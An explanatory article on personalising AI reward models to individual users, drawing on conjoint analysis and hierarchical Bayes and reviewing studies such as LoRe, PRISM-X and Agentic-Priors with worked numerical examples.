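*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the first answer disappoints 49% of users, and mixing the two in proportion disappoints everyone about half of the time. The paper also shows that when people agree, the extra parameters used to model each person separately don't improve the predictions and generally require more data.

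### Hierarchical Bayes

According to Sawtooth Software, conjoint analysts in the 1970s and 1980s usually combined all respondents' choices, although many knew this could hide important differences between people. Estimating each person's part-worths separately wasn't practical, because a respondent might answer fewer questions than there were part-worths.

Hierarchical Bayes is a compromise between the two. It assumes that each person's part-worths $\beta_i$ come from a population distribution, usually a normal one:

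$$\beta_i \sim N(\mu, \Sigma)$$

Here $\mu$ is the list of average part-worths, and $\Sigma$ describes how much people vary and which tastes go together. The software estimates $\mu$, $\Sigma$ and everyone's part-worths from all the answers at once. For a single part-worth with roughly normal errors, the result is a weighted average:

$$\hat\beta_i = w\,b_i + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

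In this formula, $b_i$ is the estimate from the person's own answers, $s$ is its standard error, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of tastes in the population.

Suppose a handle is worth 20 dollars to the average buyer, with a standard deviation of 10 dollars across buyers. One buyer's few answers give an estimate of 40 dollars, with a standard error of 20. The weight $w$ is then 0.2, and the combined estimate is 24 dollars. If more answers cut the standard error to 5, the weight rises to 0.8 and the combined estimate to 36 dollars. But if the standard deviation across buyers were only 2 dollars, the combined estimate after the longer interview would be only 22.76 dollars.

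Correlations between preferences also help. If buyers who value a large display usually value a long battery life too, a question about the display also improves the estimate for the battery. The method can therefore produce usable estimates for individuals even when each person gives fewer answers than there are part-worths to estimate. Sawtooth Software says several articles have demonstrated this, including *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis* (Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues, 1996).

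A normal curve has a single peak, so it describes two opposed groups badly. A latent class model instead sorts people into a few groups by their answers. For the annotators who disagree about length, the table shows how quickly each model would learn that someone prefers short answers. Both models start with the right average and the right amount of variation.

| Answers so far | Predicted chance of choosing short next, normal curve | Predicted chance of choosing short next, two groups |
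|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Short | 71% | 82% |
| Short, short | 80% | 89% |

The true figure for this person is 90%. The estimate based on the normal curve approaches it more slowly, but is still far better than that of the pooled model, which would always predict 50%. Real populations may have several clusters with variation inside each, and *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Chen et al., 2017) addresses this case.

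### Reward models with weights for each user

In early 2025, three groups independently proposed nearly the same reward model for individual users:

$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_k w_{uk}\,\phi_k(x, y)$$

The functions $\phi_k$ score an output on a few dimensions that all users share, and the weights $w_{uk}$ represent how much user $u$ cares about each. The weights play the same role as part-worths in conjoint analysis. The main difference is that a neural network learns the dimensions from the labels, whereas conjoint analysis takes them from a list. For a new user, the developer keeps the dimensions fixed and estimates only the weights.

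Barreto and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found that about 30 labels were enough to adapt their version to a new user. With 10 labels, it predicted about 70% of the user's choices. Their users were simulated, each liking or disliking 13 measurable features of a text. Fitting personal weights to the features of an ordinary reward model, trained without knowing who supplied each label, did no better than not personalising at all. Developers who want to model differences between annotators later should therefore record who gave each label.

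According to their theory, it is better to collect a fixed number of labels from many annotators, with few labels from each, because more labels from the same people cannot show how other people differ.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) reported large gains on real data in *LoRe*. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, later found that LoRe's released code mistakenly stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the preferred response by its punctuation. Fixing this error cut accuracy on new pairs from about 98% to 59%, no better than the original reward model. Eldagla and colleagues say that Bose and colleagues attributed the difference between the two papers' results to this error.

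Eldagla and colleagues then built their own version, which splits each user's weights into a population average and a personal deviation, much as hierarchical Bayes does. They tested it on real preferences from PRISM (1,500 participants from 75 countries) and Community Alignment (15,000 participants from five countries). On Community Alignment, the population-average weights predicted new choices about 3 percentage points better than the original reward model, but the personal deviations did not improve predictions on either dataset. For users new to the model, adapting to five labels made predictions about 1 percentage point worse.

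The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. When the researchers planted two groups with opposite tastes in the PRISM data, personal weights helped a lot. The real users evidently did not differ so simply, though they may have had weaker preferences or ones this kind of model cannot represent.

| Test | Pooled | Personal |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM with two planted groups, choices predicted | 57% | 88% |
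| Community Alignment, choices predicted | 67% | 67% |
| PRISM participants choosing among four models, share of first choices | 28.5% | 31.8% |

The last row comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the best test on people so far. In it, 530 PRISM participants returned two years later to talk to four language models without knowing which was which. The first model was unmodified. The second was trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and the third on the same ratings plus a short code for each user. The fourth had a written description of the user in its prompt.

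Participants saw one response from each model and chose a favourite. They chose each of the trained models more often than the unmodified model (22.0%) or the one with the written description (17.7%). The personal model's lead over the pooled one was borderline statistically significant. After a full conversation, participants rated the personal model 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale, but the difference in how often they ranked each model first was not significant.

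The pooled model may have done well because it could also respond to the prompt. As Kirk and colleagues point out, people with different preferences tend to ask about different things, so a model can learn which kind of answer suits each kind of question without knowing who is asking.

### One user, one question at a time

Adaptive questioning matters more here than in pooled labelling, because all the labels have to come from one person. The questioning loop is the same as in an adaptive conjoint interview.

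Suppose a model has two learned dimensions, brevity and formality. Across the population, both weights average 0, with standard deviations of 2 for brevity and 1.5 for formality. The brevity weight is more uncertain, so the software shows two equally formal answers that differ by 2 units in brevity. The user chooses the shorter one. The most probable brevity weight rises from 0 to 0.98, and its standard deviation falls from 2 to about 1.2. The formality weight is now more uncertain, so the next pair should be equally brief but differ in formality.

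*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule with more dimensions. Like polyhedral design, the method finds the most uncertain combination of weights. A language model then generates two responses that differ as much as possible along that combination. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

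Reducing uncertainty about every weight can waste questions, since some weights may never affect what the user sees. *VISTA* (2026) instead selects the survey question expected to reveal the most about the user's answers to a set of target questions. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal less than a set fraction of what the best question at the start was expected to reveal, so the number of questions varies by user.

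Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their reward model on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 choices, which the system used to learn their weights, and then 15 more between a personalised answer and GPT-4o's usual one. They chose the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The study had no pooled version for comparison, so some of the gain could have come from changes that nearly everyone liked, as most of the improvement did in the PRISM-X experiment.

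### A language model's guess as the prior

Hierarchical Bayes needs data from earlier respondents, which a new product doesn't have. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) instead asks a language model what a typical user would want. Because logit coefficients have no natural units, it asks for quantities such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. It converts the answers into average part-worths, assumes a fixed spread around them, and updates this prior as the user makes real choices.

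They tested this on seven sets of recorded choices, with 100 people held out from each. The table shows how often each prior predicted a person's choices without using any of them. The profile is whatever the survey recorded about the person, such as age and income.

| Choices | Uninformed prior | Language model, no profile | Language model, with profile | Hierarchical Bayes from a full survey, with profile |
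|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| London trips | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| Cars, United States | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

With a profile, the language model's prior beat the uninformed one by 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest gains, on the travel datasets, are inflated because the uninformed prior did worse there than random guessing, which would have been right 35% of the time for the Swiss trips and 25% for the London ones. Adding the profile lowered accuracy on four of the seven datasets, though only the drop for credit cards was statistically significant. Most of the value therefore came from the language model's knowledge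 of the task, such as that travellers dislike delays, rather than from its inferences about the individual.

The advantage also faded quickly. On three datasets, the uninformed prior was just as accurate after a single observed choice. Arcanjo and colleagues calculate how many people a company would have to survey for hierarchical Bayes to do as well on a new user's first choices. Measured by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, it would need roughly 6 to 40 people. Measured by accuracy, it would need about 6 or fewer on every dataset except beer, which would take about 65. A company that can survey a few dozen customers should usually do that instead.

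The language model's ranges were also far too narrow. Arcanjo and colleagues prompted it for a plausible range for each quantity, and on the Swiss data they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the estimates adjusted to users' choices as fast as they did with the fixed spread. In the handle example, a standard deviation 16 times too small would be about 60 cents instead of 10 dollars, and the longer interview would have moved the estimate from 20 dollars to 20.31 instead of 36. The spread of eight repeated answers from the language model was also too narrow to use.

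### Questions that a language model writes

Language models can also write the questions. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) combines conversation with Bayesian question selection to learn what an investor wants from a portfolio. *TO-GATE* (2025) trains a language model to ask useful clarifying questions. Both report better results than earlier methods, but they used simulated users, and *TO-GATE* acknowledges that real people may respond somewhat differently.

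The PRISM-X experiment suggests that the difference can be large. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate each participant, using that person's demographics and written values. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models almost exactly as people did. But GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite model only 40% of the time when it read their actual conversations, and 32% of the time when it held the conversations itself. Chance would give 25%, and the participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Simulated users may be good enough for choosing between two methods for a whole population, but they are a poor test of whether a method has learned one person's preferences.

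Richer information about the person might help. Xuan and colleagues simulated Reddit users from their past reviews and report that the simulations predicted the real users' preferences with 88% accuracy. That figure is not comparable with 40% on a four-way choice, and predicting which kind of product someone wants may be easier than predicting which conversation they will enjoy.

Few tests have involved people. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) found that responses to a system's questions varied more between users than between tasks. Participants also began to form preferences about how the system should ask questions, but the follow-up lasted three days and had only three participants, too few to show how common this is. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which matches people to the language model that suits them best, has a stronger design. In its text study, 41 people used both the new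 system and an adaptive baseline without knowing which was which. The same design would suit systems that write questions, especially if it compared them with a fixed questionnaire.

### Outputs have no feature list

A conjoint study fixes its list of features in advance, so it can vary a laptop's battery while keeping everything else the same, and the analyst knows which feature each choice reflects. Two answers from a language model differ in many ways at once. If a pair is generated to differ in brevity, the answers may also differ in tone, or the shorter one may leave out a useful example.

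Some evidence suggests that a few dimensions are enough. Shenfeld and colleagues found little improvement beyond six. GPT-4 could also label the dimensions their system learned, with names such as "Informal vs. Formal". However, a language model supplied the preferences in both tests. In the labelling test, the researchers also built the simulated users from seven named traits, so it isn't surprising that the system recovered some of them.

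The PRISM-X results are more convincing because the preferences came from people. Holding length and the other traits constant, each extra point for specificity on a ten-point scale raised a conversation's rating by 4.9 points out of 100. Each point for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, raised it by 2.3. Each additional 100 characters in the first response multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.57.

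Those effects may not hold elsewhere. In Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that always picking the response with more words matched only 51% of people's choices. They also compared their model's shared preferences with eleven named concepts, including confidence, fluency and formatting, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Seven concepts matched better than chance, but the typical cosines were only 0.03 to 0.08.

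The concept names were unreliable. Eldagla and colleagues defined each concept by examples that a language model had written, such as a confident and a hesitant version of the same answer. When a second language model wrote examples from the same instructions, the two versions of a concept had an average cosine of 0.67. For repetition the cosine was −0.25, so the two versions pointed in somewhat opposite directions. The concepts also overlapped heavily. Safety and values had a cosine of 0.98, which makes it almost impossible to tell how much someone cares about one separately from the other.

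Named attributes are therefore useful for describing what a group of people rewards and for checking that a reward model has not simply learned to favour longer outputs, but they are a weak basis for a complete model of one person's taste. It is safer to have people compare whole outputs, let the reward model learn its own dimensions, and use the named attributes only to interpret the results.

### Preferences that the questions create

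Every method so far assumes that the person has a preference before the first question. That is reasonable for someone who has bought several laptops, but someone who has never thought about how formal a chatbot should be may form an opinion during the interview.

People's general wishes about how AI should behave seem fairly stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written on this two years earlier, 92% said it still reflected their preferences. But seeing their own words probably encouraged them to agree, and 47% edited what they had written when given the chance. Judgements of particular models were less stable. Ratings, rankings, first choices and bids for a subscription agreed on the best model about 65% of the time on average, so the favourite often depended on how the researchers asked. Some of this disagreement is ordinary inconsistency, but it still limits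 what any personal model can achieve.

Explaining a question can also change the answer. In a study of robots that carry coffee, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) had each participant answer questions with and without an explanation. The explanation named the feature the robot was unsure about, such as its distance from a laptop, before the participant compared its movements. This could help people give more useful answers, but it also draws attention to that feature. The researchers had told participants the correct objectives beforehand, so they could check whether the robot learned them. Researchers can't run the same check on a person's taste in poems, because they don't know the correct answer in advance.

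An adaptive interview could reinforce a preference that it created. If the first question is about length and makes someone notice length, their later choices will depend on it more. The estimated weight for brevity will grow, and the system will give them shorter answers. Its predictions might then be accurate, even though the user would not have cared about length if the first question had been about tone.

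A developer can test for this by randomly assigning people to start with questions about either length or tone, then showing everyone the same pair of answers at the end. With 200 people in each group, the difference between the groups in the share choosing the shorter answer would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If 62% of the first group and 50% of the second chose it, the opening questions would probably have changed what people wanted, or at least what they paid attention to. Showing the pair again a week later would show whether the change had lasted.
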